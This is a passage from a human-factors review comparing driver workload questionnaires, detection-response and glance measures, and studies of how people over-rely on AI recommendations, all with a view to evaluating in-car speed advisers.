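The case for replacing the SUS is less clear. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *Self-report measures for the assessment of human–machine interfaces in automated driving*, compared it with eight other questionnaires on usability, acceptance, user experience and trust. In a simulator, 57 BMW employees used two displays for a Level 3 car. One followed design guidelines and the other deliberately broke them, for example with poor contrast and unconventional colours. Everyone filled in all nine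 questionnaires after each 15-minute drive.

All nine questionnaires detected the difference. But experts had rated the good display 5.3 out of 7 for following the guidelines and the bad one 2.3, so the test shows little about whether the questionnaires can distinguish between two reasonable designs. The researchers judged the SUS to be among the four best overall. Its two learning items were not reliable as a separate scale, which is another reason to report only the total.

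A factor analysis sorted the questionnaires' subscales into three groups, which Forster and colleagues interpreted as the look of the display, ease of interaction and intention to use the system. The SUS fell into the second group, so studies that use it would need other questions to cover the other two. The first group may partly reflect the style of the questions, because it contained most of the scales on which people choose between opposite words, such as "good" and "bad". The wording of the SUS items had a similar effect in Lewis and Sauro's analysis.

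People also had trouble with some items. They struggled to guess what others would think of a car not yet on sale, and they were unsure what "performance" meant when the car was driving. The TLX performance scale could cause the same confusion in an automated car.

The best-known questionnaire written for car technology is an acceptance scale that Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard (1997) introduced in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics*. It has nine pairs of opposite words, such as "nice" and "annoying", which people rate from −2 to +2. Averaging five of the pairs gives a usefulness score, and averaging the other four gives a satisfaction score. A driver might give a speed adviser +1 for usefulness and −0.5 for satisfaction, which would suggest that the advice is worth having but unpleasant to receive, a difference that a single SUS score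 cannot show.

The two averages may not measure separate things. *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement* (Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues, 2021) covers 128 articles that used the scale, with 6,058 participants in all. Only two of ten factor analyses found the two dimensions. Only 28 of the studies reported coefficient alpha, which was usually above 0.83. In many of the articles, the researchers were mainly interested in technical performance and seemed to have added the scale as an extra.

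Albers, Radlmayr and colleagues (2020) reviewed how researchers test displays for automated driving in *Usability Evaluation*. In the nine user and expert studies they tabulate, researchers used the SUS five times, the Van der Laan scale twice, the TLX once and the DALI not at all. They recommend combining the SUS with short interviews and with observations of where people look, how fast they react and what mistakes they make.

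They also recommend driving simulators. Albers (2024), in *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, later ran the same experiment in a simulator and on a test track. The results pointed in the same direction but differed in size, and Albers expects problems found in a simulator to be more pronounced on a track.

### Questions about the advice itself

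Researchers have long assessed whether drivers accept speed advice. Duivenvoorden, Hoedemaeker and Pauwelussen (2008), in *Assess user acceptance by small scale driving simulator research*, studied advice that helps drivers catch a run of green lights. But acceptance is an overall judgment, and advice can fail in more specific ways. It can come too late, be hard to understand or be hard to refuse safely.

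| Form | Advice came in time | Driver could understand it | Driver could refuse it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLX | General time pressure only | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| SUS | Nothing | General items on complexity and learning | Nothing |
| DALI | General time pressure only | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| AV-TLX | Time to take over | Clear displays and transparent decisions | An emergency stop button |
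| Van der Laan scale | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the forms described here covers all three. AV-TLX comes closest, but its question about time concerns requests to take over, which a driver must obey, and another of its questions concerns emergency stops. A driver who thinks a recommended speed is too fast needs to be able to ignore it and keep driving.

Refusal is also harder to rate than the other two, because drivers can judge it only if they have refused something. Albers and colleagues advise researchers to test displays in non-critical situations, where drivers may have little reason to refuse. Every driver in the speed-advice study had refused some advice, but neither form had a question about how easy or safe refusing was.

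Researchers can also assess behaviour directly. *User studies for the evaluation of human-machine-interaction with partial automated driving functions*, a German report, presents a tablet app called S.A.D.E. with standard categories for rating how people interact with partial automation. Its developers tried it in two simulator studies and on a drive in real traffic. A similar app for advice would need a category for what happens after a driver ignores a recommendation.

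Researchers could test new questions about advice much as Forster and colleagues tested their nine questionnaires. They could build one adviser that speaks too late, one that gives obscure recommendations and one that is awkward to override, and have each driver try all three and a good one. On a question about timing, drivers should then rate the late adviser worse than the good one, but rate the other two about the same as the good one.

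## Whether ratings follow a driver's measured attention

Drivers can only report what they have noticed, however well researchers write the questions. Drivers whose attention has drifted from the road may feel at ease because they have stopped doing the work, and so report an easy drive. This is the strongest argument for judging a system by what drivers do, such as where they look and how fast they react.

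Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, produced this kind of drift in a simulator. They had 27 students and research staff at the University of Windsor in Canada drive a straight highway twice, once manually and once with partial automation. For the automated drive, the researchers told them to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. In each drive they passed ten billboards with well-known logos, and afterwards they took a surprise test of which logos they had seen.

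| | Manual | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental demand (TLX subscale, 1 to 21) | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Time looking at the road or mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Separate fixations on billboards | 12.3 | 22.6 |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The drivers said that the automated drive took less mental work, and they did pay less attention to the road. The lower rating was accurate, but it is not a sign that the system was safer.

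The direction of the change in ratings is more trustworthy than its size. The published confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from 1.5 to 3.0 points, which can't be right. A rating of 19 out of 21 is also very high for holding a steady speed with no car ahead. Neither drive included an event that required the driver to step in, so the experiment shows that attention drifted but not whether the drift would have caused a crash.

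Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. Measuring workload alone would have missed these changes in behavior.

### The detection response task

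An eye-tracker records where drivers look. The detection response task measures how much attention they have to spare while driving. ISO 17488, an international standard, sets out the procedure, and most researchers follow it with small variations:

1. A device gives the driver a small signal, such as a light, a tone or a buzz on the skin.
2. The signals come at random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, so the driver can't anticipate them. Each lasts up to a second.
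3. The driver presses a small switch, usually worn on a finger, as soon as he or she notices the signal.
4. A computer records the response time. Researchers discard responses faster than 100 milliseconds, which are too fast to be real reactions, and count anything slower than 2,500 milliseconds as a miss.
5. Researchers then calculate the average response time and the hit rate, which is the share of signals that the driver answered in time.

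A driver who gets 72 signals in five minutes and misses two has a hit rate of 70 ÷ 72, or 97.2%. Each miss lowers the rate by 1.4 percentage points, and most drivers miss very few signals, so response time is usually more sensitive to small differences.

Slower responses suggest that driving is using more of the attention needed to answer the signal. In the ISO standard's figures, ordinary driving adds about 52 milliseconds to response time, compared with not driving. Having drivers also repeat numbers they have just heard adds another 99 milliseconds, and having them repeat each number one step late adds 232.

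### Glance limits and approval rules

Regulators mostly look at the driver's eyes and hands. NHTSA's guidelines on distraction, which date from 2013 and are voluntary, cover tasks that drivers do on a built-in screen, such as entering a destination. In one of the tests, 24 people do the task in a driving simulator, and at least 21 of them must meet three limits:

- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds.
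- Their average glance away from the road lasts no longer than 2 seconds.
- Their glances away from the road add up to no more than 12 seconds for the whole task.

A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in 2 seconds. The limits apply to measured glances, so a manufacturer can't meet them by showing that drivers found the task easy.

For partial automation, the main international rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and the European Union applies the regulation. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Above 10 km/h, it must respond to a driver who keeps looking away on this schedule at the latest:

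| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take over |
| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 100 km/h, the car would travel 139 metres before the first request and 500 metres before it had to begin to stop. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away.

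The regulation's main text requires an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. It does not list drivers' ratings as evidence or set a workload test, although the regulation's introduction describes these systems as reducing the driver's workload.

UNECE also acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else would pass the eye-tracking check. The billboard experiment shows how far looking and noticing can differ, since drivers in manual mode later recognised only about half of the billboards they had looked at.

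The United Nations (2025) gave notice of amendments to the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to clarify how cars should assess visual engagement. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the car checks that they are looking ahead. It argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable. Without the hands-on requirement, regulators would rely even more on gaze.

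None of these rules for partial automation covers a speed adviser, because the driver still steers and controls the speed.

### Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways

The clearest comparison of ratings with detection responses comes from an on-road study, *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019). Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Eight owned Teslas and were used to the Autopilot system, and eight had never used driving automation. Each person drove a busy stretch around Amsterdam and a quiet, straight one, both by hand and with Autopilot.

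Each of the four drives had five minutes without the detection task, which used a tone as the signal, and five minutes with it. The driver then filled in the raw TLX, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Because of missing data, the TLX results cover seven Tesla owners and the detection results cover six.

| Drivers | Road | TLX, manual | TLX, Autopilot | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot |
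|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners | Busy | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Tesla owners | Quiet | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| New to automation | Busy | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| New to automation | Quiet | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

TLX scores and response times were both higher on the busy road, by about 15 points and 99 milliseconds. With Autopilot, Tesla owners rated their workload about 23 points lower and drivers new to automation reported almost no change, but responses across both groups were 38 milliseconds slower.

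The mismatch between ratings and response times was largest for Tesla owners on the busy road. Their ratings halved, while their responses slowed by 57 milliseconds. On the quiet road their ratings fell by about as much, but their responses hardly changed. Across both groups, Autopilot slowed responses by 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, although with so few drivers the difference between roads was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

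Stapel and colleagues thought boredom was an unlikely cause of the slower responses because the drivers did not report being sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not get slower as the drives went on, and the slowdown was larger on the busy road. Their explanation is that attentive supervision takes real mental work, which experienced users underestimate.

Another possibility is that the owners rated the car instead of the task. The researchers recruited them through a Tesla forum and acknowledge that general satisfaction with the car could have lowered the workload scores. One of the owners was also the study's safety instructor, who had sat beside eight other participants before taking part. In a group of seven, a few enthusiasts could shift the average.

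The TLX ratings, which drivers gave at the end of each drive, also cover all ten minutes, while the response times cover only the last five. This difference probably doesn't explain a 23-point drop, because the researchers measured the manual drives the same way.

Stapel and colleagues describe a similar result by Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018), who had people do a visual task while driving a Volvo on real roads. Drivers rated their mental effort at 79% of the scale in manual driving and 67% with automation, but they made more mistakes on the task with automation.

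### Six to eight weeks with partial automation

Drivers may be unusually attentive in their first hour with automation because the system is new. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), at the University of Utah, tested this in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They recruited 30 people who had never used partial automation and lent each of them one of five partially automated car models to commute in for six to eight weeks. Before and after those weeks, the drivers did the detection task, with a buzz on the forearm, on a straight, busy interstate and a winding mountain one.

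| Road | Session | Manual | Partial automation | Slowdown with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight | After | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Mountain | Before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Mountain | After | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Automation slowed responses by about 40 milliseconds overall, close to the 38 milliseconds in the Tesla study, even though the studies used different cars, roads and types of signal. Drivers also missed slightly more signals with automation on. The agreement between the two studies matters more than the very small p-values that Strayer and colleagues report. Their analysis accounted for differences in drivers' response times but not in how much automation affected them, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.

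After the weeks of practice, the slowdown on the straight road had more than halved, while on the mountain road it had barely changed. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers were paying less attention to driving on the easier road. But neither a response time nor a low TLX score can show whether practised drivers had learned to supervise with less effort or had stopped supervising properly.

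Other parts of the study make the second explanation more plausible but don't settle the question. Video from the commutes showed that the cars warned their drivers more often as the weeks went by. Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving. This increased in manual driving too, so the researchers suggest that people may have become more comfortable in the car.

Strayer and colleagues report no TLX or other workload ratings from the test drives, so their study cannot show whether such ratings would have followed the response times. They did survey the drivers every two weeks about stress, enjoyment, attention and trust. Drivers said that automation made driving less stressful and more enjoyable, increasingly so over time, even though it slowed their responses in both sessions.

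Answers to the survey's questions about attention matched the video better. According to the summary by Strayer and colleagues, drivers reported doing more unrelated activities with the automation on as they gained experience, and feeling more comfortable without monitoring it closely. So people may know that their attention has drifted but be unable to report it on a form with questions only about effort and stress.

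### When ratings and measurements agree

Drivers sometimes rate their workload higher when the car takes over the steering. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, an on-road study of three cars with partial automation, eight people rated their workload higher with the automation than without it. Banks and Stanton (2016), as reviewed by Stapel and colleagues, also found higher ratings in a prototype automated car (42% of the scale) than in manual driving (27%). Neither group was large, and Banks and Stanton's drivers had no training with the system and had problems with it. Still, the ratings in both studies moved in the same direction as the detection responses in the Dutch and Utah studies.

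The study closest to speed advice is Sánchez–Mateo, Pérez–Moreno and Jiménez (2020), *Driver Monitoring for a Driver-Centered Design and Assessment*. They built a phone app that uses signals from other cars to advise drivers joining a motorway to speed up, slow down or merge. Thirteen people tried it on real slip roads near Madrid. The researchers measured their pupil width, which tends to increase with mental effort, with and without the app.

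Pupil width did not differ significantly between merges with and without the app (p = 0.55 for the left eye and 0.51 for the right). The drivers rated their workload with the app below the middle of the TLX scale and its usability above the middle of the SUS. These results are consistent with the app adding little load. However, the drivers did not rate their workload without the app, so their ratings can't be compared in the same way as their pupil measurements. A small increase in load could also easily go undetected with only thirteen drivers.

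In the same study, pupil width correlated strongly with the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a single scale on which people mark how much effort a task took. Sánchez–Mateo and colleagues took this as support for using the scale in real traffic. The result is encouraging, but they tested many correlations on only 13 people, and outdoor light also changes pupil width.

They had earlier compared three versions of the display in a simulator study of 23 people. Drivers rated one version, modelled on a speedometer, as taking more effort than the other two, but pupil width did not differ significantly between the three. The ratings may have been the more sensitive measure, or drivers may have disliked the design and expressed their dislike on the effort scale. Pupil width alone cannot rule out the second explanation.

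The researchers also used glances as a check. On the road, drivers looked at the app an average of 8.6 times per merge, for about half a second each time and 4.1 seconds in total. These averages are well within NHTSA's limits, but NHTSA wrote those limits for tasks such as entering a destination. Four seconds of looking at a phone may matter more while a driver is searching for a gap in traffic.

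Heart and skin measurements have mostly failed to detect any effect of partial automation. Strayer and colleagues describe a study by Weaver and colleagues (2022) that found no significant effect on heart rate, the skin's electrical activity or drivers' own reports of mind wandering. The physiological measures and the self-reports agreed only in showing no significant effect, which is weak evidence that either works.

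The Tesla study gives a reason for caution about such results. Stapel and colleagues recorded heart activity with a sensor on the driver's finger and found no effect of automation or of the road, although both the TLX and the detection task had easily separated the busy road from the quiet one. A measure that misses a difference that large can't settle a disagreement about Autopilot. The researchers suspect that talking and changes in grip on the wheel obscured the signal.

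Brain recordings in the Utah study had a similar problem. Scalp electrodes picked up a clear difference between driving and sitting in a parked car but no effect of automation or practice.

### Why ratings and measurements part

If workload is not one quantity, as Matthews and colleagues argue, there is no reason to expect all its measures to rise and fall together. In driving, they can diverge for some specific reasons.

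Performance can suffer from too little load as well as too much. Drivers with almost nothing to do may become drowsy or inattentive, and then respond slowly to signals while reporting an easy drive. Low demand can even raise workload ratings, because staying awake on an empty road takes effort. A researcher therefore can't tell from slow responses alone whether a driver is bored or overloaded.

Drivers can also compensate for a higher workload by trying harder, so measurements of the car show no problem. Ratings are most useful then, because drivers can report the effort before their performance deteriorates.

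Finally, different measures respond to different parts of the driving task. Partial automation replaces most of the steering and pedal work with supervision. A raw TLX score counts physical demand as much as mental demand, whereas responding to a tone mainly draws on the thinking needed to supervise. Workload ratings could therefore fall while responses to the tone slow down, and both measures could be accurate. This can't be the whole explanation for the Tesla results, because the drivers also rated mental demand lower with Autopilot.

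The table gives the patterns that these causes would probably produce.

| What is happening | Workload rating | Detection responses | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy driving with attention to spare | Low | Fast | On the road |
| Awake but thinking about something else | Low | Fast or slow, depending on the distraction | On or off the road |
| Supervising hard without noticing the effort | Low | Slow | On the road |
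| Coping through extra effort | High | Little changed | On the road |
| Drowsy | Low, or high if fighting sleep | Slow, with misses | Often still on the road |
| Overloaded | High | Slow, with misses | Moving between competing demands |

In four of these six states, a driver could give a low rating and show no sign of trouble on the form. A driver who is fighting sleep could give the same high rating as one who is overloaded. Adding the other two measures separates most of the states, but a daydreaming driver who looks at the road and answers the signals quickly would still look attentive.

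### What the detection task leaves out

People who favour ratings can reply that the detection task is also an imperfect measure of attention and changes the drive it is meant to measure. In the Tesla study, drivers rated mental demand at 32.4% of the scale before the detection task and 36.9% after it. Stapel and colleagues report this increase as significant (p = 0.027), but their F value of 3.361 (1 and 9 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. The task probably adds a little load, but this evidence is weaker than reported. Strayer and colleagues consider the task too simple to interfere with driving.

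A small, constant extra load would matter little when the same person does the task in every drive. The greater risk is that the task affects some drives more than others. A signal every few seconds gives a bored driver something to do, so the task could keep people alert in the automated drives where their attention would otherwise drift.

The task also measures only spare attention, not what the driver is attending to, so drivers who ignored the road completely could answer every signal immediately. Greenlee and colleagues, whose experiment Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe, used a task closer to real supervision. People in a simulator pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in their lane, but not when one had stopped safely. With partial automation, they became worse over time at telling the two apart, while in manual driving their performance held steady.

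Other events can affect response times far more than automation does. In the Tesla study, drivers answered about 240 milliseconds more slowly while they were talking or changing lanes, roughly six times the average effect of Autopilot, which was 38 milliseconds. The researchers removed the signals that came during lane changes and checked that removing those during speech did not change the pattern. The 38-millisecond delay is useful as a sign of mental load, but it would add only about a metre to a car's stopping distance at 100 km/h.

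For a speed adviser, researchers could measure these side effects directly. Each driver would drive with and without the adviser, both with and without the detection task, and fill in the TLX after every drive. The drives without the detection task would show how much workload drivers think the adviser adds, and the drives with it would show whether the adviser slows responses. Comparing ratings with and without the task would show how much workload the task adds. Testing all nine of Hasan and colleagues' advisers this way would take 20 drives per person, or 100 minutes at five minutes each, plus time for the forms. Their sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, so researchers would have to choose two or three advisers.

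## Whether good ratings go with safe driving and sound use of advice

A driver who answers every signal quickly may still follow a recommendation that leads to a crash, so researchers also need to test what drivers do with the advice. A good system should lead drivers to follow its advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong. Researchers can count how often drivers do both if they know which recommendations were right.

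### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose that researchers test two invented speed advisers. Drivers receive 100 recommendations from each, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX (lower is better) | 30 | 45 |
| SUS (higher is better) | 80 | 65 |
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
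| Good decisions | 82 | 88 |

A driver decides well by following a right recommendation or refusing a wrong one. Drivers using adviser A follow 76 right recommendations and refuse 6 wrong ones, for 82 good decisions, while those using B follow 72 and refuse 16, for 88. Adviser A gets better ratings on both questionnaires, but its drivers accept 70% of its errors, compared with 20% for B. Counting how often drivers comply would also be misleading, because they follow 90 of A's recommendations and only 76 of B's.

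If drivers kept the same habits, A would lead to more good decisions than B only if the advice was right more than about 91% of the time. But refusing a sensible speed usually delays the driver a little, while following a dangerous one can cause a crash. If the advice were right 95% of the time, and following an error did ten times as much harm as refusing a good recommendation, bad decisions would do about twice as much total harm with A as with B.

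### Making people think before they accept

Most measurements of overreliance come from outside driving, and the experiments described here used scripted AI systems. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured it as the percentage of wrong suggestions that people agreed with. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

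Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs push people to think for themselves before they accept advice. Another group worked without AI.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
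| Found it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | |
| "I would like to use this system frequently," 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.13 |
| "I found this task difficult," 1 to 5 | 2.86 | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| "The system was complex," 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse when the advice was wrong than people who had no advice. The designs also seem to have made people do slightly worse when the AI was right, since both AI groups did equally well over all the questions. Judging by the averages, people using the designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, against 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

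Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages support only part of this. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust, liking and difficulty were not significant. The liking question is almost identical to the first SUS item, and answers to it hardly differed between two kinds of design with very different rates of overreliance.

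People who rated the task as more difficult tended to do worse when the AI was right, but to be better at finding the right ingredient when it was wrong. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. So a low difficulty rating can go with good or bad decisions, depending on whether the advice was correct.

The forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among them, the share who chose both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The designs would also need changes for use in a car, which travels 833 metres in 30 seconds at 100 km/h.

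Counting every agreement with wrong advice slightly overstates overreliance, because some people would have made the same mistake on their own. Researchers can avoid this by having people decide before they see the advice, then counting how many switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Drivers can't announce a decision every few seconds, so a simulator can instead record their speed before each recommendation.

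Errors also need to be common enough to measure. An adviser that issued 40 recommendations in a trial, 1% of them wrong, would give a wrong one in fewer than half of the trials. Researchers would have to plant errors, as Buçinca and her co-authors did, although people may be more suspicious of a system that is wrong a quarter of the time than of one that rarely fails.

### Preferred explanations and missed errors

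An earlier experiment shows a clearer conflict between preference and performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge whether the fat in a meal exceeded a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave a recommendation and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. All 65 people in this part of the experiment used both kinds of explanation.

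| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| People who trusted it more | 65% | 35% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. People therefore accepted 52% of the AI's errors with the explanation they preferred and 37% with the other. When the AI was right, the small difference was not significant.

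Preferences also depended on what people were doing. When Buçinca and colleagues asked a separate group to predict the AI's answers, 62% preferred the similar meals. In a third study, 8 of 11 people who talked through their reasoning also preferred the similar meals. The researchers suspect that speaking made people examine the explanations more closely. Interviewing drivers during a trial could also change how they use the advice.

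People also misjudge how much a system has helped them. Buçinca's 2020 paper cites Green and Chen, who found that people more confident in their performance tended to perform worse, and Lai and Tan, who found that people could not estimate their performance accurately. The 2021 paper describes a similar result in education, where students thought they had learned more from easy, passive teaching but did better on tests after more demanding lessons.

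### More information and more effort

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, found that a design could raise workload and improve decisions. Online volunteers acted as mission commanders deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied six charts of the planned landing and made a decision, then saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer" and could change their minds. Some also received background information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of those volunteers had to answer questions about it.

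In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI was always right. People ended up agreeing with it about 90% of the time, with or without the background information. Those without the information changed their minds more often to match the AI and reported less effort. Based on this experiment alone, it would have been sensible to leave the information out.

The second experiment, with another 90 people, used an AI that was right in 60% of cases. People given the background information agreed with it significantly less often when it was wrong (p = 0.0006), but still did so about 40% of the time. They also rated effort and mental demand higher on the TLX. The paper gives F values of 3.57 and 6.54 for these differences but no p-values, which would be roughly 0.03 and 0.002 based on the degrees of freedom in its other tests. Ratings of frustration and success did not differ significantly.

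Srivastava and colleagues also made some people mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain. This tended to increase mental demand and effort too, but it did not significantly improve their decisions. You therefore can't tell from a TLX score whether the effort helped people catch errors.

The results may not apply directly to driving. The volunteers were novices with no time limit, and the researchers had chosen errors that novices could detect. A driver may have only a few seconds to check a recommended speed, so the extra information could arrive too late or take attention away from the road.

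### Why workload and performance can part

Yeh and Wickens (1984) proposed an explanation for such results in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*. They built on the theory that people have separate pools of attention, and that performance depends on how much a task demands from each pool and whether two tasks compete for the same one. They argued that ratings depend mainly on the total effort people invest, especially in working memory, which holds the information they have in mind. People can report what passes through working memory but not the automatic processes outside it.

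The theory predicts three common mismatches:

- When people try harder, their performance improves but their workload ratings rise.
- When people take on a second easy task, their ratings rise more than their performance suffers, particularly if the two tasks draw on different resources.
- When a single task gets harder, performance can suffer more than the ratings suggest, particularly if the difficulty lies in carrying out a response.

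Yeh and Wickens tested the theory in three experiments in which people tracked a moving target and searched their memory for items. Performance and rated workload both rose when people invested more effort, as the theory predicted. But physical responses affected the ratings as much as perception and thinking did, which the theory had not predicted.

In an earlier experiment, people used a display that predicted where a cursor was heading. It helped them control the cursor, but they rated the workload higher than their performance would suggest, because they had two things to watch. A recommended speed on a dashboard also gives drivers something extra to watch. *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* (Wickens and Yeh, 1988) lists extra display elements among the causes of this kind of mismatch between ratings and performance, so a useful adviser could get a worse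 TLX score than no adviser.

Later researchers, including Hancock and Gerald Matthews, distinguished dissociations from insensitivities, in which only one of the two measures changes. *The Workload and Performance Relationship in the Real World* (Oron-Gilad, Szalma and colleagues, 2008) sets out all the combinations in a grid. The table uses the paper's names for the cases and adds a possible cause of each for a driver using a speed adviser.

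| Rated workload | Performance | Name | Possible cause with a speed adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Improves | Association | Good advice saves the driver some thinking |
| Falls | Same | Performance insensitivity | The advice saves effort on a drive that was already going well |
| Falls | Worsens | Dissociation | The driver follows bad advice without checking it |
| Same | Improves | Workload insensitivity | The advice helps without the driver noticing |
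| Same | Same | Control | The advice makes no difference |
| Same | Worsens | Workload insensitivity | The advice does harm without the driver noticing |
| Rises | Improves | Dissociation | The driver works to check the advice and makes better decisions |
| Rises | Same | Performance insensitivity | The driver makes up for awkward advice by trying harder |
| Rises | Worsens | Association | The advice distracts or confuses the driver |

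Choosing the adviser with the lower workload rating works well when lower workload goes with better performance. It is dangerous when workload and performance both fall, because the questionnaire makes the system look like a success. When both rise, as in the second Mars experiment, a designer who chose this way would reject the better system.

The results that Gerald Matthews compiled include three watch-keeping tasks in which people who reported more effort on the TLX performed better, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32. Matthews and colleagues also note that workload and performance can rise together when a task is challenging and enjoyable, as in some video games.

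### Detailed explanations and slower steering

In the Virginia Tech dissertation *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) tested how much a car should tell its driver. In a simulator, 39 people aged 19 to 30 used three voice assistants in a Level 3 car, which drove itself for part of each trip. The assistants differed only when the person was driving. Eight seconds before a hazard, one named both the hazard (such as obstacles in the lane) and its consequence (such as the lane being blocked in 600 feet), another named only the hazard, and the third named only the consequence.

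| | Hazard and consequence | Hazard only | Consequence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who ranked it first | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| DALI workload, 0 to 100 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| Time until steering | 6.15 s | 4.89 s | 4.67 s |
| Time until braking | 5.18 s | 4.93 s | 4.39 s |

Drivers preferred the fullest message but took about 1.5 seconds longer to steer with it than with a message that gave only the consequence. With an eight-second warning, that left them 1.85 seconds on average instead of 3.33. Wang cites a recommendation to allow drivers at least 3 seconds to respond to a change on the road. No one crashed in the simulator, and braking times did not differ significantly.

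Wang measured the times from the start of each message, so drivers may have waited for the longer message to finish. Wang doubts this explanation because braking did not differ significantly. But the braking times followed the same order, so message length remains a plausible cause. The delay would matter to a real driver whichever explanation is correct.

Wang's printed p-values are about a third of those that the F values imply. For the effect on steering time, p should be about 0.017 instead of 0.006, so the effect is still significant at the usual 0.05 level. For workload, p should be about 0.08 instead of 0.026. Wang correctly treats the difference in workload as not significant, but the most popular assistant did have the highest workload rating. Preference and workload ratings can therefore conflict with each other as well as with driving performance.

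Drivers may have had good reason to dislike the consequence-only message. They said it surprised and confused them, and they changed their acceleration more abruptly than with the hazard-only message. Wang associates abrupt changes with stress and aggressive driving. Drivers therefore steered fastest with the least popular assistant but did not drive most smoothly, and a researcher who measured only steering speed or only smoothness could reach the wrong conclusion.

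### A driving coach that everyone liked

Toyota Research Institute researchers studied a different use of advice, in which an AI teaches people before they drive. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), 41 people who had never driven on a race track watched an AI coach drive four laps in a simulator and give explanations during two of them. Participants drove before and after watching, and the researchers measured how close they came to the racing line, the fastest path around the track.

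| What the coach provided | Participants | TLX score after watching | Change in distance from the racing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 13.1 | Got worse |
| Spoken directions | 10 | 14.0 | Improved, significantly better than no explanation |
| Spoken directions and reasons | 11 | 14.2 | Improved, not significantly better than no explanation |
| Line drawn on the track and spoken reasons | 10 | 11.9 | Improved, significantly better than no explanation |

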